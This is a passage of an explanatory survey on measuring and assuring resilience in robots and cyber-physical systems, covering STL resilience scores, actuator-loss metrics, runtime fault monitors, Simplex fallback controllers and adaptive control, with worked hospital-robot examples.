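A buyer may care less about an average than about a deadline. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define resilience with two time limits. The system must recover from a violation of some requirement within a time α, and must then keep meeting the requirement for at least a time β. They write this in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time:

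R(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

Here φ is the requirement, for example "at least 8 deliveries an hour". The formula means that φ may be false (¬φ) until (U) some moment no later than α, after which it is always true (G) for a period of β. The score is a pair of numbers:

(α − time taken to recover, time spent recovered − β)

A positive first number means the system recovered with time to spare, and a positive second number means it stayed recovered for longer than required.

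Let both limits be 30 minutes and the requirement 8 deliveries an hour. Robot A reaches that rate at minute 28 and holds it for the remaining 32 minutes, which gives it a score of (2, 2). Robot B recovers at minute 15 and works normally for 45 minutes, so it scores (15, 15). Both pass, and robot B has far more margin. The verdict changes with the minimum rate that the hospital sets:

| Minimum deliveries an hour | Robot A | Robot B |
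|---|---|---|
| 3 | (30, 30) | (15, 15) |
| 8 | (2, 2) | (15, 15) |
| 9.5 | (−30, −30) | (15, 15) |

If the minimum is 3 an hour, robot A never violates the requirement and does better than robot B. If the minimum is 9.5 an hour, robot A never recovers. The result depends on the minimum even though the robots are the same, so the hospital has to set the minimum before the test.

Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers separate because they see no neutral way to trade one against the other. A system that scores (2, 5) stays recovered for longer than one that scores (3, 3) but takes longer to recover, so neither ranks above the other. The method does rank a system that meets both limits above one that misses at least one. For example, in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), which uses the pairs to compare control strategies, (1, 1) beats (−1, 2) because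 the second system recovered one time unit too late.

The basic formula covers only the first recovery. If robot B broke down again at minute 50, it would still pass, because it had already worked for 35 minutes. A tester can add an operator that applies the same limits at every moment, so that the worst episode sets the score. However, this can affect the score at the end of the recording, when no time remains to show that the system stays recovered. In a simulated flight by Chen and colleagues, a delivery drone never broke its height limit, yet it scored (4, −4) under the stricter version because the recording ended.

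A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues judge the same flight resilient overall, even though the drone did not always recover in time. The drone had to carry packages to the roofs of two buildings and keep at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building. Its load made it climb in an unsteady spiral, and it broke the distance rule repeatedly. Both time limits were 4 seconds, but in the worst episode the drone took 4.25 seconds to get back to a safe distance, which gave it a recovery score of −0.25. Chen and colleagues do note some small negative values.

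That judgement is reasonable for a late package, but much less so for a drone that spends four seconds too close to a wall, because a gust could make it crash. The formula treats a safety constraint like any other requirement that a system may break and then meet again.

The logic also allows strict requirements. A hospital could demand that the robot recover its delivery rate within 30 minutes and never stand in front of a fire door. Robot B would then fail, however quickly it resumed deliveries. This seems a better way to include harm than subtracting points, which a robot could earn back with extra deliveries.

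### Losing control of an actuator

A robot may also have to finish a task while one of its own parts works against it. After the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired the module's thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters eventually counteracted them until Nauka ran out of fuel. Motivated by this event, *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) studies actuators that keep their full power but no longer follow the controller's commands. It defines a system as resilient if it can still reach every target, whatever those actuators do.

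Reaching the target is not enough if the trip takes a week. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, therefore compare the shortest time to a target before and after the malfunction:

quantitative resilience = smallest value, over all targets, of (shortest time before ÷ shortest time after)

The "shortest time after" assumes that the uncontrolled actuator does whatever causes the longest delay and that the controller responds as well as possible. The result lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means no delay.

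For example, a platform on a straight rail might have three identical drives, each of which can add up to 1 metre per second in either direction. Working together, they cover 30 metres in 10 seconds. If one drive pushes backwards at full power, the platform moves at only 1 metre per second and needs 30 seconds. Its quantitative resilience is the ratio of these times, 10/30, or one third. Losing control of a working part can be worse than losing the part, since a drive that stopped working would leave a speed of 2 metres per second and a ratio of two thirds.

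The value for n identical drives is (n − 2)/n. It is zero for two drives, because the faulty one can hold the platform still, and 0.8 for ten. An engineer can use a formula like this early in a project to decide whether another drive is worth its price.

The exact calculation applies to "driftless" systems, in which the speed depends only on the present commands. A drone is not driftless, because momentum and gravity also affect its motion. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) covers more general linear systems and gives upper and lower bounds, because the value could not be calculated exactly. If the lower bound is 0.25, the damaged machine needs at most four times as long as it did before the damage.

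The 2021 paper also applies the method to a simplified model of a spacecraft with 14 thrust components. Six are indispensable, because losing control of any one would put some targets out of reach. Among the other eight, the worst loss makes a manoeuvre up to 6.8 times slower. For one change of orbit, however, Bouvier and colleagues report a slowdown of up to 151 times after the loss of components that include two they had just rated as nearly harmless. The two results can't both be right, because the 6.8 figure is by definition the worst case over all manoeuvres. The example illustrates the method, but its numbers need checking.

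Quantitative resilience also assumes that sensors report the uncontrolled actuator's output in real time, so that the controller can counteract it immediately. The equations don't account for walls or people, so a hospital robot could have a value of 0.8 even if its fastest route to the laboratory ran through a waiting room. The measure is best suited to the narrow question of how much a malfunction could delay the robot. If a blood sample keeps for 25 minutes and the trip normally takes 10, a value of one third is not enough, because the trip could take 30 minutes.

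### Ten ways to run a household robot

The measures so far need a fairly simple description of what the robot is doing, such as its delivery rate or position. A household robot told to clear the table must make a long chain of decisions, and two robots may both finish after very different amounts of difficulty. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, attempts to measure that difficulty. Its "embodied agents" are simulated robots that plan their actions using a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text. The study compares ten planning methods on 400 household tasks that involve finding, handling and carrying objects. The researchers disturbed the robots' surroundings, moved or changed objects, and reworded instructions.

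One set of three resilience measures is based on Woods's concepts of rebound, robustness and graceful extensibility. It leaves out his fourth concept, sustained adaptability, because that is harder to observe in a single run.

- Recovery cost is the extra work between the moment a run departs from normal and the moment it returns to acceptable execution. For every step in between, the researchers multiply the time taken, relative to the normal time, by a measure of excess effort. They add up the results and divide by the normal amount of work still to do. Excess effort includes planning, movement, repeated attempts, lost progress and added risk. For example, four steps that each take twice the normal time, with an excess effort of 3 and 10 units of work remaining, cost 4 × 2 × 3 ÷ 10 = 2.4.
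- Instability, written β, is the largest change in how much a run fluctuates, divided by the size of the disturbance that caused it. A robot has a high β if a slightly different wording of the same instruction sends it into repeated replanning.
- Stress capacity, written λ*, is the highest level of stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the robot still works acceptably.

"Normal" is defined by undisturbed runs at the same stage of the same kind of task, which is fairer than comparing a robot that has just started with one that has nearly finished.

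A robot can pass the stress capacity measure even if it has broken too many constraints. The measure uses five ratios, for progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and constraint violations, and a ratio below 1 means that the robot has missed the minimum standard. Stress capacity is the average of the lowest few ratios. If two are averaged, a robot that scores 0.8 on constraints and 1.3 on its next-worst item passes with 1.05. The researchers also define a stricter check that uses only the lowest ratio, but they chose the average for the published stress capacity because they considered a minimum too rigid. For a robot that works near people, being rigid about constraints would be an advantage.

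The measures did respond to disturbances. Average recovery cost rose from 11.6 in undisturbed runs to 36.3 in disturbed ones, and it increased with the severity of the stress, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The results for six of the ten methods and the study's baseline planner show how differently they behaved:

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability β (lower is better) | Stress capacity λ* (higher is better) |
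|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |
| Baseline | 53.0% | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded almost equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. A buyer who compared only success rates would have missed this difference. However, CoPAL's runs were longer overall, averaging 4,846 simulation steps to Reflexion's 4,390.

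No method was best on every measure. CoPAL had the highest stress capacity, InnerMono was the most stable, and ReAct had the lowest recovery cost. ReAct's recovery cost may be misleading because it also had one of the lowest success rates. The recovery period ends when the robot returns to acceptable execution, so it is unclear how to count a run that never returns. If the calculation leaves out such runs, a method's worst failures don't raise its recovery cost. CycleVLA failed more than three-quarters of its tasks but still had a higher stress capacity than Reflexion. The plain baseline came second on both stability and stress capacity, which suggests that more elaborate planning doesn't automatically make a robot more resilient.

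### When one gain costs another

The researchers then tried to improve each property with a targeted change to the planning software. To reduce recovery cost, they added a layer that detects problems such as repeated tool failures or outdated object locations and gives the planner hints. Recovery cost fell from 59.1 to 33.7, but the task completion score also fell, from 0.887 to 0.819.

A running record of what the planner had finished and what remained, added to improve stability, reduced step-to-step fluctuation by about 20 per cent. However, the main instability measure barely changed, from 0.6788 to 0.6772, and completion fell from 0.903 to 0.750, which is a poor trade-off for most users.

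The third change addressed robots that got stuck under heavy stress, waiting or receiving the same feedback repeatedly. A monitor prompted them to do something useful or stop. Completion rose from 0.833 to 0.917, while recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. The increase may be acceptable, since a robot that gives up early saves a lot of effort.

The researchers conclude that resilience involves trade-offs and that developers should choose a balance for each use. The results support this for these three changes, but they don't show that the trade-offs are unavoidable, because a better recovery layer might cut costs without leaving tasks unfinished.

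All of these tests were run in simulation, where repeated failures do no physical damage, and *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* leaves to future work whether the results carry over to physical robots. A language model scored each run for progress, sensible action and efficiency. Those scores feed into the stability measure, so scoring mistakes would distort it. The researchers report similar resilience profiles with three different language models and infer that resilience depends more on the whole system than on the model's size. But all three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the comparison is weak evidence about much larger ones.

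### A robot arm in the dark

*Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a real robot arm that sorts red, green and blue objects from a conveyor belt into three boxes. The arm learns by watching a person do the job. It estimates its confidence for each object, and if that is below 0.4, it leaves the object to the person and learns from what they do. The person can also correct the arm's mistakes.

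Performance was the share of the last five objects the arm sorted by itself. Once the arm was working steadily, the team switched off the lights above the conveyor belt, which changed the colours the camera recorded. The share fell to zero. With more teaching, the arm learned to sort in the dark and got back above its threshold. The team had set this threshold at 0.4, the lowest share during the earlier steady period, so two objects out of five were enough.

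This generous threshold makes the result look better than it was. During the 82 rounds used to assess the disruption, the arm was above the threshold 72 per cent of the time, but the person had to intervene in 44 of them (54 per cent). The arm did recover, but a good part of the resilience came from the person. Rimawi and colleagues make this easy to see by reporting human effort as a separate measure. They describe the work as exploratory, with one robot and a five-object window that they had not yet varied.

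The experiment ran for 208 rounds and continued after the team had repaired the fault. When the lights came back on, the arm's performance fell again because it had adapted to the dark, and it had to be taught again before it could sort in normal light. A test or performance curve that ended at the first recovery would have missed the second drop.

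## How does a robot detect a failure and switch to a fallback?

The sorting arm recovered because a person stood beside it, noticed its mistakes and taught it again. A hospital robot alone in a corridor at night has to manage without that help, at least until somebody arrives. Its software works through a loop of six steps. For the failed lidar, they might look like this:

1. Detect: the distance readings stop arriving or stop making sense.
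2. Diagnose: the software establishes that the lidar has failed and that the camera and wheel sensors still work.
3. Choose a response: the options are to crawl by camera, stop, or call a porter.
4. Act: the wall-following program takes over and slows the robot down.
5. Check: the software compares the robot's progress along the wall with what it should be.
6. Return to service: the lidar restarts, passes a test, and the normal planner gets control back.

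In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a real robot packed reels in 40 trials while a monitor checked for failures and triggered recovery routines that engineers had defined beforehand. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the recovery routine worked in 13 of those 15 cases. The robot therefore recovered from 72 per cent of its failures without help, and it completed 35 of the 40 trials. Of the five unrecovered failures, the monitor missed three and the recovery routine didn't work in two, but these numbers are too small to show which problem is more common.

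### Three kinds of runtime monitor

The most direct kind of monitor checks the machine's state against a formal specification. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of an aircraft that must never come within 30 metres of the leader of its formation. With the leader at (x₁, y₁) and the follower at (x₂, y₂), the requirement is:

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0

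An engineer can read this rule and test it exactly, but the test depends on accurate positions and may raise the alarm too late. A follower that is 31 metres away and closing fast still meets the requirement, although it may no longer have room to turn away, so a useful check has to predict violations.

Another kind of monitor compares sensors that should agree. If the wheel sensors report three metres of travel and the lidar reports two, the wheels may be slipping. FuzzOD, the monitor in the self-parking car, works in a similar way. Two sources can reveal only that something is wrong, but with a third, the software can usually identify which one disagrees with the others. Hobbs and colleagues also mention simpler checks, such as watching for a missing "heartbeat" signal from a component or a value outside a reasonable range.

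The third kind looks for inputs unlike the training data, which matters most for learned components. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a method that works as follows:

1. A neural network learns to compress the training images and rebuild them.
2. In operation, it rebuilds each new image. The error is usually larger if the image is unfamiliar.
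3. The monitor compares this error with the errors on a separate set of familiar images. If only 3 in 1,000 of those came out as badly, the new image gets a value of 0.003.
4. The monitor turns these values into a strangeness score, M, which is high when many of them are small.
5. It keeps a running total, S, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The running total follows the rule:

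new S = max(0, old S + M − δ)

Subtracting the constant δ from each image's score lowers the total while the images are ordinary. Suppose δ is 2, the alarm threshold is 10, and ordinary images score 1. One strange image with a score of 6 raises the total from zero to 4, and the next four ordinary images bring it back to zero. Three such strange images in a row raise it to 12 and set off the alarm.

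Koutsoukos tested a variant of this method on airport images. The training images showed aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and people served as the unfamiliar class. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of detection, was about 0.85. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image picked at random, the monitor would therefore rate the unfamiliar one as stranger about 85 per cent of the time. That rating is useful, but it is a poor basis for stopping a vehicle without other evidence.

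An unfamiliar image can also be harmless. For example, a new poster in the corridor changes the image but not where the robot should drive. Koutsoukos therefore also describes giving more weight to errors in the parts of the image that influence the learned component's output.

### Missed faults and false alarms

All these monitors need a threshold. A sensitive setting catches more faults but also stops the robot more often for no reason. The right setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift should almost never fail to detect a person between its closing doors, whereas an unnecessary stop matters less because people can usually take the stairs.

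False alarms can lead to deaths if they make people switch off a safety system. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft had dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. But one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore measured when pilots themselves would want a recovery to start, and decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

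A hospital can work out how many false alarms it can afford. Suppose 5 of every 100 deliveries fail, the monitor detects 4 of them, and each early detection saves 10 minutes. That saves 40 minutes. If each false alarm costs 15 minutes because the robot has to go back and start again, the saving is gone after 2.7 false alarms in the 95 good trips, a rate of 2.8 per cent. In general:

break-even rate = p/(1 − p) × d × (time saved per detected failure ÷ time lost per false alarm)

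Here p is the share of trips that fail and d is the share of failures that the monitor detects. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a more detailed formula of this kind and applies it to simulated robot arms with learned controllers. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on at most 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. In 15 comparisons with real monitors, stopping at the alarm never worked out better than leaving the robot alone.

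Those limits would be too strict for many hospital robots. Every failure in the experiment was a task that ran out of time, so stopping early could save only time. Preventing a collision with a patient would justify many wasted trips. Still, a test with no false alarms may prove little. *RoboMonitor* reports none in its 40 real-world trials, but a system with a true false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent per trial would have a 5 per cent chance of producing that result.

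### Choosing a response

After detecting a failure, the software has to choose a response that suits it. The Sentinel monitor, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), distinguishes erratic behaviour, in which successive actions conflict, from steady behaviour that makes no progress. Erratic movement may cause a collision, so the robot should stop quickly, while a robot that has merely stalled often has time to retry.

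Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested responses by restoring the simulator to points along each run and trying different actions from each one. They counted a point as recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing the task from there was at least 50 per cent. In one set of 66 failures, 14 contained a recoverable point if the controller simply carried on, and 34 did if a scripted recovery was also an option. The script froze the arm, released anything the gripper was holding, and pulled back before the controller resumed.

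In other conditions the same script reduced the chance of recovery. An alarm's usefulness therefore depends on the response that follows it, so engineers should test the two together. They write such scripts in advance, but responses that a robot learns or finds after the fault need further assurance.

### Using an unverified controller safely

Engineers use runtime assurance when they cannot verify the normal controller well enough. Its best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

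*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains switching to a fallback with two sorting programs. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complex to verify. The computer runs the fast program under a time limit and checks that its output is in order. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. A small verified program also prevents the fast one from adding, changing or deleting items. The user therefore always gets a correct list, usually quickly.

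A controller for a machine has three corresponding parts:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. In the hospital robot, this is the learned planner.
- The safety controller is the verified fallback, such as a simple braking program.
- The decision module, which engineers must also verify, determines which of the two controls the machine.

Checking a steering command is harder than checking a sorted list, because there may be no single correct command. In Sha's solution, the decision module rejects a command if it might put the machine in a state that the fallback can't stabilise. It accepts any other command, even a poor one.

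*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) states the condition more formally. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the fallback can take over from there and keep the machine in admissible states from then on. The decision module has to switch while the state is still recoverable. A robot moving at full speed ten centimetres from a patient may be in an admissible state, since it has not touched anyone, but that state is no longer recoverable.

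Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller uses complex, efficient software. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

Simplex lets engineers update the learned planner without verifying the safety mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the planner. If the planner triggers the fallback every few metres, the robot may be safe but will get little done.

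*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can do a different job from the normal controller. This difference makes the fallback easier to verify but limits what the guarantee covers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, in simulated driving with faulty high-level commands, protecting the vehicle's immediate safety was not enough to ensure that it carried out its mission correctly. Similarly, the hospital robot could brake correctly for every patient and still go to the wrong ward. To be resilient, it needs a second fallback that preserves some of its function, such as the wall-following program.

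Some later designs don't require the fallback to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general idea, in which the fallback generates a path to safety and the monitor checks it before the machine depends on it. If the next path fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. Even a neural network can then serve as the fallback, if the monitor's predictions are accurate.

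### When must the robot brake?

For example, when a robot approaches a standing patient, the switching point depends partly on how far the robot travels before it starts to brake. If it moves at speed v and braking starts a time t after the alarm, that distance is v·t.

The brakes then slow it at a constant rate a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The fallback can succeed only if the distance d to the patient satisfies:

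d > v·t + v²/(2a) + margin

The decision module must switch to the fallback while the robot still has room to stop. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, with a delay of 0.3 s and a braking deceleration of 1.0 m/s², travels 0.45 metres during the delay and about 1.13 metres while braking. It needs about 1.58 metres to stop, plus a safety margin.

The margin has to include the half-metre the robot must keep from any person and the distance it can move between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common way to allow for this movement, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one time step. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can move 0.15 metres between checks. With both allowances, it should start the fallback at about 2.2 metres.

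Now a cleaner mops the corridor, and the robot can slow down at only 0.5 m/s². It still travels 0.45 metres during the delay, but braking now takes 2.25 metres, so it needs at least 2.70 metres to avoid contact. A rule that engineers verified for the dry floor triggers the fallback nearly half a metre too late, even with its margin. Without the margin, the robot would still be moving at about 1.1 m/s when it reached the patient.

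The rule is wrong in this example because the wet floor has weakened the fallback, even though the braking program has no bug and the decision module follows the rule exactly. Hobbs and colleagues warn more generally that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. Engineers can use a range of values for *a* and plan for the lowest, but then the robot will brake early on dry floors too. They can also make the robot slow down whenever its wheels begin to slip. At 1.1 m/s it can stop within 1.54 metres on the wet floor, which is less than it needed at full speed on the dry one.

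The formula also assumes that the patient stands still. The robot takes 1.8 seconds to stop on the dry floor and 3.3 seconds on the wet one, so a patient walking towards it at 1 m/s would add 1.8 or 3.3 metres to the distance it needs.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the image monitor waits for three strange frames from a camera that takes 20 a second, it adds 0.15 seconds to t and about 0.23 metres to the distance. Waiting reduces false alarms, but the robot has to leave more space.

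### Spares that fail together

A fallback also needs working parts. Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, and its main weakness is common-cause failure. If each of two lidars fails on one trip in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip only once in a million. But if 5 per cent of the failures have a common cause that disables both lidars, such as steam or a faulty update, the robot loses both about once in 20,000 trips, which is about 50 times as often.

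Identical software offers even less protection, because each copy will make the same mistake when it receives the same input. According to *GURU* (2026), these shared faults are the main common-cause concern in digital control systems for nuclear power. The established defence is design diversity, which means performing the same function with different designs. The Boeing 777, for example, has two different flight controllers as well as redundant hardware.

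The hospital robot has some diversity because it uses both a camera and a lidar. However, both may miss a clean glass door because light passes through it. An ultrasonic sensor would probably detect the door. The camera and lidar may also depend on the same battery and computer.

Simplex has the same weakness if its parts share too much. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, and that safety depends on the fallback and the decision module running correctly. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component runs on time. Otherwise, a learned planner could delay the brakes by using all the processor's time, even if it never sent a bad command.

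As a further safeguard, Auto GCAS's specification forbids an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, because faulty navigation data could lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A monitor therefore has to check whether its own information is reliable, and the operator needs another plan for when it isn't.

Using different programs doesn't help when the problem is in the hardware they share. The learned planner and the braking program rely on the same tyres, so the wet floor causes trouble for both.

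### Handing control back

When the braking program slows the robot in front of a patient, the robot needs less distance to stop, so the alarm condition clears almost immediately. If the learned planner gets control back at that moment, it speeds up and triggers the alarm again. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out the motors and makes the robot alternate jerkily between braking and speeding up.

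Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to return control from the fallback to the primary controller. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the alarm condition clears, while a latched system keeps the fallback in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other latched systems wait for a person to reset them.

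A milder remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. The hospital robot could start braking when it reaches its minimum stopping distance, but resume normal driving only after it has had a metre to spare for five seconds.

The release condition should also cover the original fault. A restarted lidar may work for two minutes and fail again, so the robot could crawl for a while and compare the lidar with the camera before it speeds up. The sorting arm's performance fell when the lights came back on, which is another reason to test at this stage. Strict conditions make a relapse less likely, but they keep the robot out of normal service for longer.

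### A fighter jet with blended control

A system can also mix the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this in 14 scenarios over five flights of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits.

The software, called Guardrails, continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. From this it calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then combines the commands:

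command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ equals e^(−βh), where h is the margin before a limit is reached and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As the margin disappears, λ rises towards 1. At λ = 0.25, the combined command is three-quarters the pilot's and one-quarter the backup's.

In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and later to descend below the lower one, but Guardrails kept the aircraft within both. The weight never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. It dropped quickly when the pilot turned away from the limit, so no separate handover is needed.

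The g-force limits held less exactly. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the model. The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority, but preferred to leave more with the pilot. They report success in all 14 scenarios, which is fair if the small overshoots are acceptable.

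These flights are good evidence that the method can take and return control of a full-size aircraft, but weaker evidence that it can recover from faults, because no sensor or actuator failed in the reported tests. The model also did not include wind.

### A humanoid that has to keep its balance

A walking robot may fall if it freezes mid-step, so it has no simple equivalent of braking. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a balancing program as the fallback for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints. A monitor estimates whether this program could still bring the robot to a stable standstill within three seconds.

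The monitor learns from simulated trials to predict whether the robot can recover, because the robot's body is too complicated for a short formula. In each trial, an exploration program steers the simulated robot into an unfamiliar position that may still be recoverable, and the balancing program tries to recover from it. During operation, the balancing program takes over if the predicted risk is too high or if the state is too unfamiliar, since the monitor treats such states as unrecoverable. The design is latched, meaning that the balancing program then keeps control until the robot stands still.

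Feng and colleagues tested such estimates by comparing each one with the outcomes of 1,000 simulated trials. They report large improvements in the monitor's accuracy and in the range of states it covers. The monitor also worked on the real robot without further training.

The evidence relies on a learned estimate of the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, unlike a proof about a braking robot. But the simulated trials varied ground friction and the robot's body mass, so the monitor makes some allowance for a slippery floor, at least within the range of friction that Feng and colleagues simulated.

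## Can a robot adapt or learn its way out of a failure and still be assured?

Balancing and wall-following programs help only with failures that engineers prepared for. Suppose one of the hospital robot's wheels starts to drag for a reason nobody foresaw. The robot could measure how its movement has changed and correct for it, or try other ways of driving until one works. If it has knocked something over, it could use skills learned from earlier mistakes to put things right. Researchers have made all these methods work on physical machines. Assurance is harder, because the robot no longer behaves as it did when the hospital approved it.

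### Measuring the change and correcting for it

An adaptive controller keeps an estimate of how the machine responds to commands and updates it during movement. Take a tracked robot, and let b be the response of one track:

actual speed = b × commanded speed

On a healthy robot, b is 1. After a fault, the track turns at only 30 per cent of the commanded speed. The controller commands 0.3 m/s, measures 0.09 m/s, and gradually lowers its estimate of b to 0.3. It then commands 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1 m/s, and the track moves at 0.3 m/s again. The correction is the same whether the cause is a worn motor or mud. But if the highest possible command is 0.8 m/s, the track can't exceed 0.24 m/s, however good the estimate is.

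Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC-VFM*, built a fuller version for a small tracked vehicle:

estimated response = B + Φθ

B is the response of the healthy vehicle, Φ is a neural network trained beforehand on driving data and pictures of the ground, and θ is a set of four numbers that the controller adjusts while driving. In an indoor test, the vehicle drove figures of eight while the team repeatedly cut the speed of its right track by 70 per cent, with no signal to the controller. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from the planned path was 10.2 cm without adaptation and 7.0 cm with it.

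The vehicle also took part in Learning Introspective Control (LINC), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's *LINC*, the software should continually compare a machine's behaviour with a learned model, change the control law if the difference threatens stability, and inform the operator. In tests at Sandia National Laboratories in 2023, a person steered the vehicle by joystick, and it used a simpler version of the controller without ground images. One exercise used a winding course with about 25 cm to spare on each side of the vehicle, and the organisers degraded the vehicle's tracks during the run. Over four runs, the error in forward speed fell by 42 per cent and the error in turning speed by 19 per cent, but the vehicle took about 2.5 times as long.

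That comparison favors the adaptive controller. Lupu and colleagues measured the error against the driver's joystick commands when LINC was off, but against a path from planning software that put safety first when LINC was on, and a slow, cautious path is easier to follow. The adaptation did help the planner, which used the updated estimate to choose paths that the damaged vehicle could still drive.

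More recent LINC results come from boats. In late 2025, Boeing's Aurora Flight Sciences and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested keeping a 1.5-metre boat in position beside a 5-metre one, as if to transfer supplies. The hazards included wind and thruster failure. A human pilot kept the boat in the safe zone 63 per cent of the time unaided, 82 per cent with AI assistance and 94 per cent when setting only goals such as speed and position. Recovery after a hazard was 34 per cent faster with assistance and 61 per cent faster in the more automated mode, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs*. The gains are large, but Aurora did not report the number of runs or give separate results for wind and thruster failure. The comparison was with a human pilot, so the results don't show how much better the system is than a conventional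 autopilot. Another contractor, Peraton (2025), reports successful tests on a damaged Army ground robot and a crane.

The same approach can keep a legged robot walking. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tested a walking robot by suddenly restricting the joints of its front right leg to 30 per cent of their normal range, or by adding a 5 kg load. The robot estimated the change in its body and altered its gait, using the stiff leg as a crutch. In the harshest conditions, a controller without adaptation failed early, while the adaptive one walked for longer and drifted less. The robot was designed to estimate physical quantities that people can interpret, which should also help an engineer check whether it has identified the damage correctly.

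### Searching a map of gaits

A robot that has lost a leg may need an entirely different way of walking. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, a paper that *Nature* published in 2015, gave a six-legged robot a stored map of gaits to try. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a computer simulates millions of gaits on an intact robot. It sorts them by how much of the time each leg touches the ground and keeps the fastest of each kind, about 13,000 in all.
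2. When the real robot notices that it has slowed down, it picks a promising gait from the map and tries it.
3. It corrects the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones. If a gait that relies on the broken leg is slow, the robot therefore becomes less likely to try others like it.
4. It stops when a gait reaches more than 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted anywhere in the map.

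Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times for each condition. These are the median speeds, compared with a standard hand-designed gait:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
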